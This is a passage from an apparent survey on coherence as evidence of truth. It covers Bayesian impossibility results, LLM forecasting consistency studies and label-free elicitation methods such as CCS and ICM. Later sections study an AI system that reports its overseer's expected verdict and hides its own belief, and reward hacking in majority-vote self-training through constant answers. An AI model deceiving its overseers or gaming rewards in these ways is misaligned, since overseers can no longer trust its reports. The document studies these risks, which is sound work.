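In *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995), Merricks accepted the proof but looked at the probability of individual beliefs, not of the whole set. Charles Cross replied in *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999) that BonJour's theory concerns beliefs that a real person has held over time while taking in observations, so the probability has to take that history into account.

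In 2002, Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson pointed out that Klein and Warfield had compared the probabilities of the statements themselves, ignoring that someone had reported them. For example, suppose that Tweety is one of 100 animals in a zoo: 45 flying birds, 4 penguins, 1 ostrich and 50 mammals that cannot fly. Each source reports independently and is four times as likely to make its statement if the statement is true as if it is false.

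| Statements | Probability that all are true, before any reports | After a report of each statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, cannot fly | 5% | 17% |
| Bird, cannot fly, penguin | 4% | 39% |

After the third report, all three statements together are more probable than the first two were before it, because a report that Tweety is a penguin is also evidence that Tweety is a flightless bird. Klein and Warfield's arithmetic still holds when both sets are judged on the same reports. After all three reports, the first two statements are 42% likely to both be true, and all three are 39% likely to be true together.

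### Why no measure of coherence tracks truth

The remaining question was whether a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, all else being equal. Philosophers call a measure of coherence truth conducive if this holds for sets that score higher on it. They usually assume that the sources are independent and somewhat credible, and they compare only sets whose sources are equally reliable.

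Philosophers have not agreed on how to measure coherence. One proposal is the overlap between statements, P(A and B)/P(A or B). Another, from Tomoji Shogenji, is P(A and B)/(P(A) × P(B)), which is high when unlikely statements agree. In the zoo example, adding the statement about the penguin lowers the overlap from 0.05 to 0.04 but raises Shogenji's measure from about 0.18 to 3.6. Two impossibility results apply to all such proposals, because they cover any measure that depends only on the probabilities of the statements.

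Bovens and Hartmann published the first result in 2003. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, present it as a conflict between four assumptions:

- Coherence is a property of sets of statements of any size.
- For any two sets, either one is more coherent than the other or they are equally coherent.
- The coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of its statements.
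- Other things being equal, the more coherent a set is, the more confident we should be that it is true.

Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the n statements are false. Let x be the probability that a source reports a statement if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if it is true. For independent, equally reliable sources,

P(all true | reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

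Bovens and Hartmann define reliability as r = 1 − x, so it is 0 for a source that answers at random and 1 for one that never reports a falsehood. They compare two sets of three statements that were equally likely to be entirely true at the start:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true after reports, r = 0.9 | All true after reports, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
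| Set 1 | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Set 2 | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

When sources are very reliable, the main risk is that a single statement is false, which is more likely in Set 1. The risk of two false reports becomes serious when sources are less reliable, and it is much higher in Set 2. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability.

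Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, objects that a measure could avoid the problem by giving both sets the same score. This doesn't work under Bovens and Hartmann's original definition of truth conducive, which requires equally coherent sets to be equally probable, because these two sets are not. Bovens and Hartmann's own solution is to give up the assumption that any two sets can be compared by coherence. They count one set as at least as coherent as another only if it does at least as well at every level of reliability, so Sets 1 and 2 have no ranking.

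Olsson proved a second result for the simplest case, in which two witnesses make the same claim. Each witness is either perfectly reliable or guesses at random, and we do not know which. If h is the probability of the claim before the reports and r is now the probability that a witness is reliable, the probability of the claim after both reports is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

The table applies the formula to a robbery with ten suspects and one with four. It also shows how likely each witness is to be reliable, given that the two agree.

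| | Named suspect did it, r = 5% | Named suspect did it, r = 60% | Witness is reliable, r = 5% | Witness is reliable, r = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten suspects | 21% | 97% | 7% | 91% |
| Four suspects | 33% | 94% | 6% | 81% |

Two witnesses who guess are less likely to name the same suspect when there are ten suspects than when there are fewer, but each suspect is also less likely to be guilty before the witnesses testify. The lower chance of accidental agreement matters more if many witnesses are reliable, and the lower prior probability of guilt matters more if few are.

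For two identical claims, a measure of coherence can depend only on h. For any fixed r, the value of the formula falls as h rises from 0 to r/(1 + r), then increases. By choosing r, Olsson can put this minimum anywhere between 0 and one half. So if a measure gives different scores to two values of h in that range, he can find an r for which the more coherent case is less probable. A further step covers values of h above one half. A truth-conducive measure must therefore give the same score to every pair of identical claims, however surprising their agreement is.

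Shogenji's measure fails this test, because it equals 1/h, which is 10 for ten suspects and 4 for four. The overlap measure passes, because it is always 1 when claims are identical, but it can be lower when the evidence is stronger. If two people say that a die landed on one, the overlap is 1. If 99 people say so and another says that it landed on one or two, the overlap is only 0.5, even though this is much better evidence that the die landed on one.

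The table also shows that when two witnesses name the same suspect out of ten, the probability that the suspect is guilty can be 21% or 97%, depending on how many witnesses are reliable. In practice, this limit matters more than any ranking of sets. Lewis had hoped that enough coherence would make a claim highly probable even if we knew only that the sources had some credibility.

### Responses to the impossibility results

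One response is to change what "other things being equal" means. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, shows that some plausible versions of this condition avoid Bovens and Hartmann's result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding too many things fixed makes coherence truth conducive by definition. Bovens and Hartmann (2005), in *Why There Cannot Be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence*, replace a single coherence score with several numbers.

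Others accept the results and look for a weaker link between coherence and truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent of two sets was usually also the more probable one under almost all the established measures. Coherence could then be a useful rule of thumb if the cases we meet resemble the simulated ones.

Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, suggest that coherence may instead be a sign that the sources are reliable. In the table above, agreement between two witnesses raises the chance that each is reliable more with ten suspects than with four, whatever the value of r. Shogenji's measure therefore ranks the two cases correctly for reliability, though not for truth. But Schubert later proved that no coherence measure ranks every case correctly for reliability.

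None of these results affects the use of incoherence as a warning, as in the consistency checks described earlier.

### The two conditions that remain

Two conditions together guarantee that agreement between reports of the same claim makes it more probable:

1. Each source has some credibility of its own, so that a single report makes the claim more probable: P(A | E) > P(A).
2. The sources err separately, so that once we know whether the claim is true, one source's report tells us nothing about what another will say.

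Under these conditions, each report multiplies the odds by a number greater than 1. Condorcet's theorem on majority votes rests on similar conditions. Agreement can still be evidence when the second condition holds only approximately. The witness who copied one time in ten still added some evidence, but much less than one who never copied. The first condition sets only a minimum, and agreement is stronger evidence the further each source exceeds it.

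When all the answers come from one source, the conditions for coherence to be evidence of truth require that the source does better than chance on that kind of question and that its answers don't share the same mistakes.

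## How closely consistency follows accuracy in practice

On questions with known answers, researchers can check how often consistency and accuracy go together. People use such measurements to support three claims. The first is that the more consistent of two models is probably the more accurate. The second is that a model is wrong more often on the questions where it contradicts itself. The third and strongest is that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim, mixed for the second and poor for the third.

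### Ranking forecasters

Paleka and colleagues tested 14 forecasters on questions from forecasting sites and 12 on questions written from news articles. They compared the average size of each forecaster's consistency violations with its Brier score after the events resolved. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column of the table shows whether a forecaster could pass the check by answering 50% to every question.

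| Check | Forecasting sites, arbitrage metric | Forecasting sites, frequentist metric | News, arbitrage metric | News, frequentist metric | Always answering 50% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 | No |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | No |
| But | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 | No |
| And | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 | Yes |
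| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 | Yes |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Or | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 | Yes |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | – |

The 0.92 correlation for the conditional check is the highest of 40 noisy figures, so it probably overstates the link between consistency and accuracy. The same check still reached about 0.7 on the news questions. Negation, the simplest check, gave a negative correlation on those questions.

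The last column may explain the differences. On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50% had correlations of 0.63 to 0.77. Of the seven checks that such a forecaster would pass, six had correlations between −0.36 and 0.30. A forecaster can do well on many simple checks by giving uninformative answers close to 50%, but this does badly on the conditional checks. The "and" check doesn't fit this explanation, and the pattern is weaker on the questions from forecasting sites.

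These samples are small. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.58 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.85 among 14 forecasters, and −0.12 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.49 among 12. Even these intervals are too narrow, because several of the forecasters were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as Llama 3.1 8B answering without reasoning, so their result applies only to forecasters that beat a constant forecast of 50%. A developer with no outcomes to check cannot tell which forecasters those are.

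Part of the correlation also exists because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. To see how well a general test of ability predicts forecasting accuracy, Paleka and colleagues compared Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The correlations were 0.55 for questions from the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly with Brier scores on both sets, but with so few forecasters the difference could be due to chance.

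Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a closer link between consistency and accuracy among 15 newer models. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in each of four ranges or in some combination of them. The model answered the 14 questions about each stock in separate sessions. The researchers then used the answers to calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked.

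The profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216. The rankings by profit and Brier score still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but Brier score separated only 32. Coherence can therefore rank models whose accuracy is too similar to tell apart, but a hundredfold difference in coherence may correspond to a very small difference in accuracy.

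The stock returns dated from August to December 2025, and several of the models had training data from after that period. A model that had memorized the returns would be both accurate and coherent, which would strengthen the correlation between the two. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times the next-day figure. Nobody will know for years whether the more coherent models are also more accurate on such questions.

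### Questions asked together or separately

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether recent models make consistent forecasts. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from live prediction markets, and judged their logical consistency "largely mature". When exactly one of several outcomes could happen, all 21 models scored at least 0.993 out of 1 for giving probabilities that added up to 100%. When one outcome implied another, as a Bitcoin price above $220,000 implies one above $200,000, the models ordered the probabilities correctly 90% to 99.9% of the time.

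A year later, Yuan and colleagues measured large violations in GPT-5.1, a newer model than any of those 21. For pairs of opposite questions, whose probabilities should add up to 100%, the average squared error in the total was 0.047, equivalent to every total being off by 22 points. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, it was 0.224, equivalent to 47 points.

The difference probably comes from how the researchers asked the questions. In Prophet Arena, a model received one set of information about an event and forecast all its outcomes together. In one answer about a football match, GPT-4o gave Real Madrid a 70% chance of winning, a draw 20% and Al Hilal 10%. A model can easily make three numbers add up to 100 when it gives them together. The information also included current market prices, which are already nearly coherent. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 forecast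 questions one at a time, with a new web search for each, and blocked prediction markets from the search results.

Andrews and Sarkar tested how grouping questions affects coherence. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions about a stock in one request, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would cause. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing questions with little logical connection made the forecasts less coherent. GPT-5.1 also became consistent when it received related questions together, as described earlier.

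Asking related questions separately is closer to how people use these systems, because such questions usually come from different users. It is also more informative about accuracy. Across the 21 models, scores for putting probabilities in the right order have a rank correlation of only about 0.24 with Brier scores, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score for making probabilities add up but the worst Brier score, 0.303, which is worse than always answering 50%.

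### Consistency in stronger models

Chess allows a cleaner test, because researchers can make an engine stronger without changing anything else by letting it search more positions. When Fluri and colleagues raised Leela's search from 400 to 3,200 nodes per position, failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Each doubling of search cut failures by roughly the same factor, between 1.4 and 1.9. If the trend continued, cutting failures a hundredfold would take between about 160 and 6,000 times as much search.

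Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, and concluded that differences in consistency between superhuman engines of different design do not necessarily follow the usual measures of performance. The same is true of language models. The most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's study was GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, ahead of newer commercial models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Consistency doesn't improve steadily with model size either. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tested four small open models on simple claims, such as which of two mountains is higher. Each model rated the same claims in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The table shows the average guaranteed profit, per dollar staked, from betting on the differences between a model's two ratings.

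| Model | Parameters | Guaranteed profit | Claims with a profit above 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 15 cents | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 2 cents | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 6 cents | 13% |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 7 cents | 8% |

Within a single format, the 3-billion and 7-billion Qwen models had almost no typical incoherence, but they also put nearly all their probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A model that is certain of everything will satisfy many checks, because intermediate probabilities are harder to keep consistent with one another. Dragonevskiy concludes that larger models seemed more coherent partly because they were more confident without justification. SmolLM3 behaved more sensibly and was more confident about real places than invented ones. All four models are tiny by current standards, so the result is a reason to be cautious about the measure but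 is little evidence about the largest models.

### Finding the wrong answers within one model

Even a perfect ranking of models by consistency would not show that inconsistency identifies a model's wrong answers. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, and we then reword every question:

| | Answers that changed after rewording | Original answer right among those | Original answer right among the rest |
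|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 9 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Model B | 40 | 24 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

Model A is more consistent and more accurate. But within each model, an original answer was equally likely to be right whether or not it later changed, so a user would gain nothing by distrusting the answers that changed.

Real models fall somewhere between this case and the ideal one. Ding found that the share of a model's samples that agree on an answer predicts whether the answer is right, but often weakly. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

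In Yuan and colleagues' results, GPT-5.1 was less consistent but slightly more accurate on questions from prediction markets than on questions from sources such as economic databases. Its squared error on opposite pairs was 0.077 on the market questions and 0.016 on the others, while its Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.158. The two groups of questions differ in difficulty, so this is not a fair test of consistency as a warning sign. Still, someone who compared the groups by that check alone would have put more trust in the less accurate forecasts.

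Dragonevskiy's results are more encouraging. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent about countries' capitals and about which of two people is older. It was very incoherent about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, which Dragonevskiy interprets as a sign that the model's knowledge of these relations is uncertain. If so, incoherence could be a useful warning of unreliable answers, but the comparison does not include the model's accuracy on each relation.

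### Making a model more consistent

A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models does not show that changing a model's consistency would change its accuracy. The repair methods described earlier mostly improved accuracy a little or not at all, and GPT-5.1 became less accurate when it reconciled its own forecasts.

One reason is that the inconsistencies are small. Moving each pair of opposite forecasts to the nearest pair that adds up to 100% lowers their total squared error by exactly half the square of the gap between their original sum and 100%. For GPT-5.1, this reduction is about 0.012 per question, or about 7% of its average Brier score of about 0.164 over the original questions and their opposites. The check cannot detect the remaining error, some of which is unavoidable because the future is uncertain.

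Improving one kind of consistency can also worsen another. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule.

Dragonevskiy adjusted the answers of the smallest Qwen model to the nearest coherent ones and checked the results against known facts. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of opposite claims but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases, where the adjustment averaged answers that were no better than chance.

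There is better evidence that training a model to be accurate makes it more consistent. Even without a reward for consistency, Yuan and colleagues' system cut violations by 37% to 67%, depending on the kind of rule. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a similar effect in OpenForecaster-8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B trained on forecasting with reinforcement learning. On Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028, the trained model's arbitrage violations were 15% smaller overall. They fell by 75% on the "and" check, 67% on the consequence check and 33% on paraphrases. Violations on the "and" and consequence checks were already small, which limited their effect on the total. Under the frequentist metric the overall improvement was only 4%, and the model became less consistent on opposite questions.

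## Which labelling a label-free method settles on

Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and only one is correct. A rule that opposite statements must get opposite labels eliminates none of them, because reversing the answers in any set gives consistent labels for the opposite statements. A method that relies on such a rule needs something else to lead it to the correct set. On the fourth view, it ends up with whichever concept is most prominent in the model, which may not be truth.

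### Why any feature fits the rule about opposites

Burns and colleagues expected few features of a language model other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions does equally well on the loss that CCS minimizes.

The proof takes a few lines. Let h be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Take a probe that outputs p⁺ = h for the statement ending in "Yes" and p⁻ = 1 − h for the one ending in "No". Then

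consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe's verdict on a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h. It therefore has the lowest possible loss while reporting only whether the number of letters is even.

A second theorem shows that any probe, including one that has found the truth, can be changed to give any other labelling without changing its consistency loss. The change replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on every question where the two labellings disagree, which only changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. The confidence loss also stays the same, provided it rewards outputs near 1 as much as outputs near 0. The original confidence loss rewarded only outputs near 0, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.

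The theorems don't show that training would ever produce such a probe. A real probe is a weighted sum of activations, so it can detect only what the network represents linearly. Training can find different low-loss probes depending on the model, the prompt and the training algorithm, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no reason why these factors should favour a probe that tracks truth.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

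They tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by using CCS and two simpler methods to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The simpler methods were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means, which sorts them into two clusters. All three did well until the researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. So did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, and some did so perfectly.

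The next experiment used a more realistic prompt than one ending in "Banana". It introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking her beliefs.

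In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and deliberately misclassifying companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it never gave her answer to the current question. Almost half of the CCS probes misclassified companies but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

The effect was weaker in a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result, and her dislike of capitalism had no visible effect. Fine-tuning may have made the correct answer more prominent.

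Even an ordinary choice of prompt changed the result. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla's accuracy was poor with a standard prompt and better with one that asked for literal interpretation and careful research. A developer without labels would not know which prompt to use. CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, although PCA does not use consistency. This suggests that the consistency rule contributed little to what CCS found.

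### A preference the model could not guess

In the film reviews, the model represented the right concept, but another one was more prominent. Wen and colleagues also tested what happens when nothing connects the right concept to the task. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems. They kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. ICM then labelled the pairs using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, instructed only to judge which poem was better.

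ICM did no better than guessing, as Wen and colleagues intended. The model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The search still labels every pair, and the labels may be perfectly coherent.

### Data where truth is not the most prominent feature

Canavan and colleagues ran the most thorough tests, using datasets they built without the convenient properties of the usual benchmarks. They assumed that a developer has a base model, unlabelled examples of a hard task, and labelled examples of a much easier one. The easy examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

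The researchers compared several methods, including label-free ones (CCS, PCA and bootstrapping from the model's own labels) and easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on the easy examples and applies it to the hard ones. They did not run ICM, but in earlier work bootstrapping had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's. The comparison gave the label-free probes an advantage, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

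Their first datasets contained a feature unrelated to correctness that might distract the model. For GSM8K, the model had to pick the correct solution from two. In one version, the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or used a different tense. LIAR consists of political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning, and Civil Comments consists of comments from news sites.

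| Data | Concept the prompt asked for | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct solution | A professor's opinion | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| LIAR | Factual accuracy | Political leaning | All but the PCA ensembles matched leaning better than accuracy |
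| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All but bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well or better |

When the prompt asked about political leaning instead, every method labelled by political leaning. The labellings therefore seemed to match the prompt only when it asked for the more prominent concept. Canavan and colleagues infer that political leaning is more prominent in the model than factual accuracy, but they did not measure prominence separately.

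### Lopsided data and questions without an answer

People looking for rare failures will have mostly good examples, which is a particular problem for CCS. If every claim in the data is true, every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false. CCS subtracts the average of each group before training, which should then remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the two words.

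On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did become much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all of them were wrong, both did about as well as on balanced data, or better. By the same argument, both should have failed in that case too, and Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising.

Their more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75. Easy-to-hard generalization, which does not use those examples, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

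The label-free methods had done poorly even on balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) blame distracting features such as length. But a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could score well by recognising that model's style. The scores may therefore overstate how well the methods detect malice.

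The third problem is that some questions have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with liberal and conservative opinions. A good method should give correct solutions a high score, wrong ones a low score and opinions something in between. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores),

where Var is the variance and the two kinds of statement count equally. If correct solutions score 1, wrong ones −1 and all opinions 0, the result is 100%. If the opinions also split evenly between 1 and −1, it is 50%.

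Every label-free and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. Bootstrapping marked all the liberal opinions as correct. CCS mainly separated maths from politics, which is a coherent but useless way to divide the data. Canavan and colleagues concede that this mixture of statements is unrealistic and that the sharp difference between the two kinds misled some methods.

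### Combining probes and adding easy labels

If the most prominent concept is the wrong one, the right one may be the second or tenth most prominent. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading PCA directions. One version weighted the probes by whether they agreed with the rest, and another by how well they ranked the easy labelled statements. They also trained a single probe using the CCS loss on the hard examples and the correct labels on the easy ones.

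Only the PCA ensembles labelled political statements more by accuracy than by leaning, and they did not do the same for sexually explicit comments. None of the combinations worked reliably on all three problems. An earlier proposal, normalising activations separately within clusters, did not noticeably reduce the effect of the professor's opinion.

A developer would not notice most of these failures. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. There would be no correct labels to test it on, and a good score on GSM8K would be weak evidence that it worked. The researchers did not test fine-tuning, and their models answered without reasoning first. Larger models or other methods might do better.

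### What people believe

For a model more capable than people, the most worrying possibility is that a label-free method settles on what people believe instead of what is true. Representing writers' beliefs should help a model predict what they write, and those beliefs also tend to be consistent with one another. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs could satisfy the same consistency rules as the model's own knowledge. Adding more rules would not help much if people's beliefs satisfy those too.

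Suppose someone trained a language model only on text from before 1930, when most geologists thought continents did not move. Labelling "South America was once joined to Africa" false and "land bridges explain why the two have similar fossils" true would be coherent, and the model would have seen both labels defended many times. Even if the model had worked out from coastlines and fossils that continents move, a label-free method could easily return the geologists' opinion.

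The usual benchmarks cannot reveal this problem. The correct answers in TruthfulQA are what well-informed people believe, so a method that finds well-informed opinion gets the same score as one that finds the truth. A commenter on Wen and colleagues' summary of their work wrote that the method's value for this problem depends on cases where an AI knows well what people want to hear but believes something else.

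Burns has replied that a model will represent only a few features that resemble truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there will be so few. One way to pick out the model's belief would be to ask questions that no person can answer. A feature for human opinion should be undecided on these, while the model's own belief could be definite. But people also hold confident opinions about things they don't understand, as the geologists did.

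### The case for coherence

Wen and colleagues rely on mutual predictability to exclude the other coherent labellings. For 100 separate pairs of opposite statements, the rule that the two statements in a pair get opposite labels allows 2¹⁰⁰ labellings. Mutual predictability favours the few in which all the labels follow a concept the model recognises, so a labelling without a pattern would score badly.

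This rules out far more wrong concepts than logic does, but not all of them. Once several left-wing statements are labelled "true", a model can easily predict the same label for the next left-wing statement. Bootstrapping also chooses each label based on other labels, and it failed on political statements.

It is also unclear how much mutual predictability contributes in practice. A researcher who mentored follow-up experiments wrote in the same discussion that the experiments had made him more sceptical of its importance. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, describe a probe built on the same idea that did about as well as CCS. They attribute this to both methods looking for a wide gap between two groups of examples.

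Another reply is that the prompt can name the concept. For example, ICM prompts the model to judge which response is "more helpful and harmless", and a prompt that mentioned the sun would probably have solved the poem test. A researcher replicating ICM thought these descriptions, together with logical consistency, mattered more than mutual predictability. But the prompts for LIAR named factual accuracy, and most methods still followed political leaning. Naming a concept helps when the model connects the words to the right distinction strongly enough to outweigh other distinctions.

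*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives a theoretical reason to trust the pretrained model's choice. Many labellings can fit whatever correct labels a developer has, and the paper recommends choosing the one to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole. Pretraining uses the largest available sample of data, so the model should be the best practical approximation to the process that produced the data, and this gives it the best worst-case guarantee of any available basis for choosing. But if that process is people writing, the most probable labelling may be the one that people would write.

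### An impossibility theorem for training with feedback

Using labels does not remove the ambiguity. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, whether or not it is true.

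Their example is a system that judges whether computer code is correct and learns from an engineer's verdicts. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that every verdict during training is right. A system that reports its own belief about the code and one that predicts the engineer's verdict can then both earn full marks.
2. Outside the training data, there is some code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system calls it faulty, and the other one calls it correct.
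3. If the training procedure has no preference between systems that do equally well in training, it may produce either one.

Therefore, no such procedure can guarantee an honest system, even with perfect feedback. A companion theorem covers the case where the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training. Predicting the engineer's verdict then scores higher than answering honestly, so under the theorem's assumptions every sufficiently capable system will learn to predict the verdict.

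The main theorem shows that a dishonest system is possible, not that it is likely. It does not apply to a procedure that favours honest systems for another reason, such as because honesty is simpler to learn or because the developers can inspect the system's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and they say honesty may be hard even to define without this assumption.

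The theorem does not cover CCS, which only reads a finished model's activations and gives the model no feedback. It does not cover ICM's search for labels either, but fine-tuning a model on those labels is closer to the situation the theorem describes, with the labels in the engineer's place. If the labels contain systematic mistakes, such as a popular misconception, a capable model can learn those mistakes too.

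## What happens when consistency becomes the training target

A consistency score can be a good sign of accuracy until someone trains a model to raise it. The score may then keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. This is a Goodhart effect, in which a metric stops tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes the target.

### Useless outputs that score well

Every coherence objective gives a high score to some useless output, called a degenerate solution. The table lists the main degenerate solutions and what prevents each one.

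| Objective | Degenerate solution | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss in CCS | 50% for every statement | The confidence loss |
| Confidence loss in CCS | 0% for every statement | The consistency loss |
| Mutual predictability in ICM | One label for every example | Logical rules |
| Negation and paraphrase checks on forecasts | 50% for every question | Conditional checks |
| Probability of the whole solution | Very short solutions | Probably, averaging over length |
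| Average entropy per token | Repetitive padding | Nothing in the reward |
| Majority vote | One answer to every question | Nothing in the reward |

No constant forecast passes both the conditional check and the negation check. A constant forecast passes the conditional check only if it is 0% or 100%, and both of those values fail the negation check.

Wen and colleagues tested how much ICM depends on its logical rules by removing them. Without the rules, the search almost always gave every example the same label on Alpaca, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. They report that removing the rules often leaves ICM's best result unchanged but makes this kind of collapse more likely. They therefore credit mutual predictability with most of the method's success, though on Alpaca it seldom worked without the rules.

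The rules also differ in strength. On Alpaca, exactly one of "A is better" and "B is better" must be true, so a search can't label every claim true or every claim false. The rule for maths problems only forbids marking two different answers correct, so a search could mark every solution false without breaking a rule.

### Why agreement is a risky reward

In majority-vote training, the average reward on a question is the share of solutions that give the most common answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all the solutions agree, even if their answer is wrong.

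Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that a model could earn this maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. A model that always solved every problem would earn the same reward. Training is likely to reach whichever behavior is easier to learn, and on hard problems that may be the constant answer.

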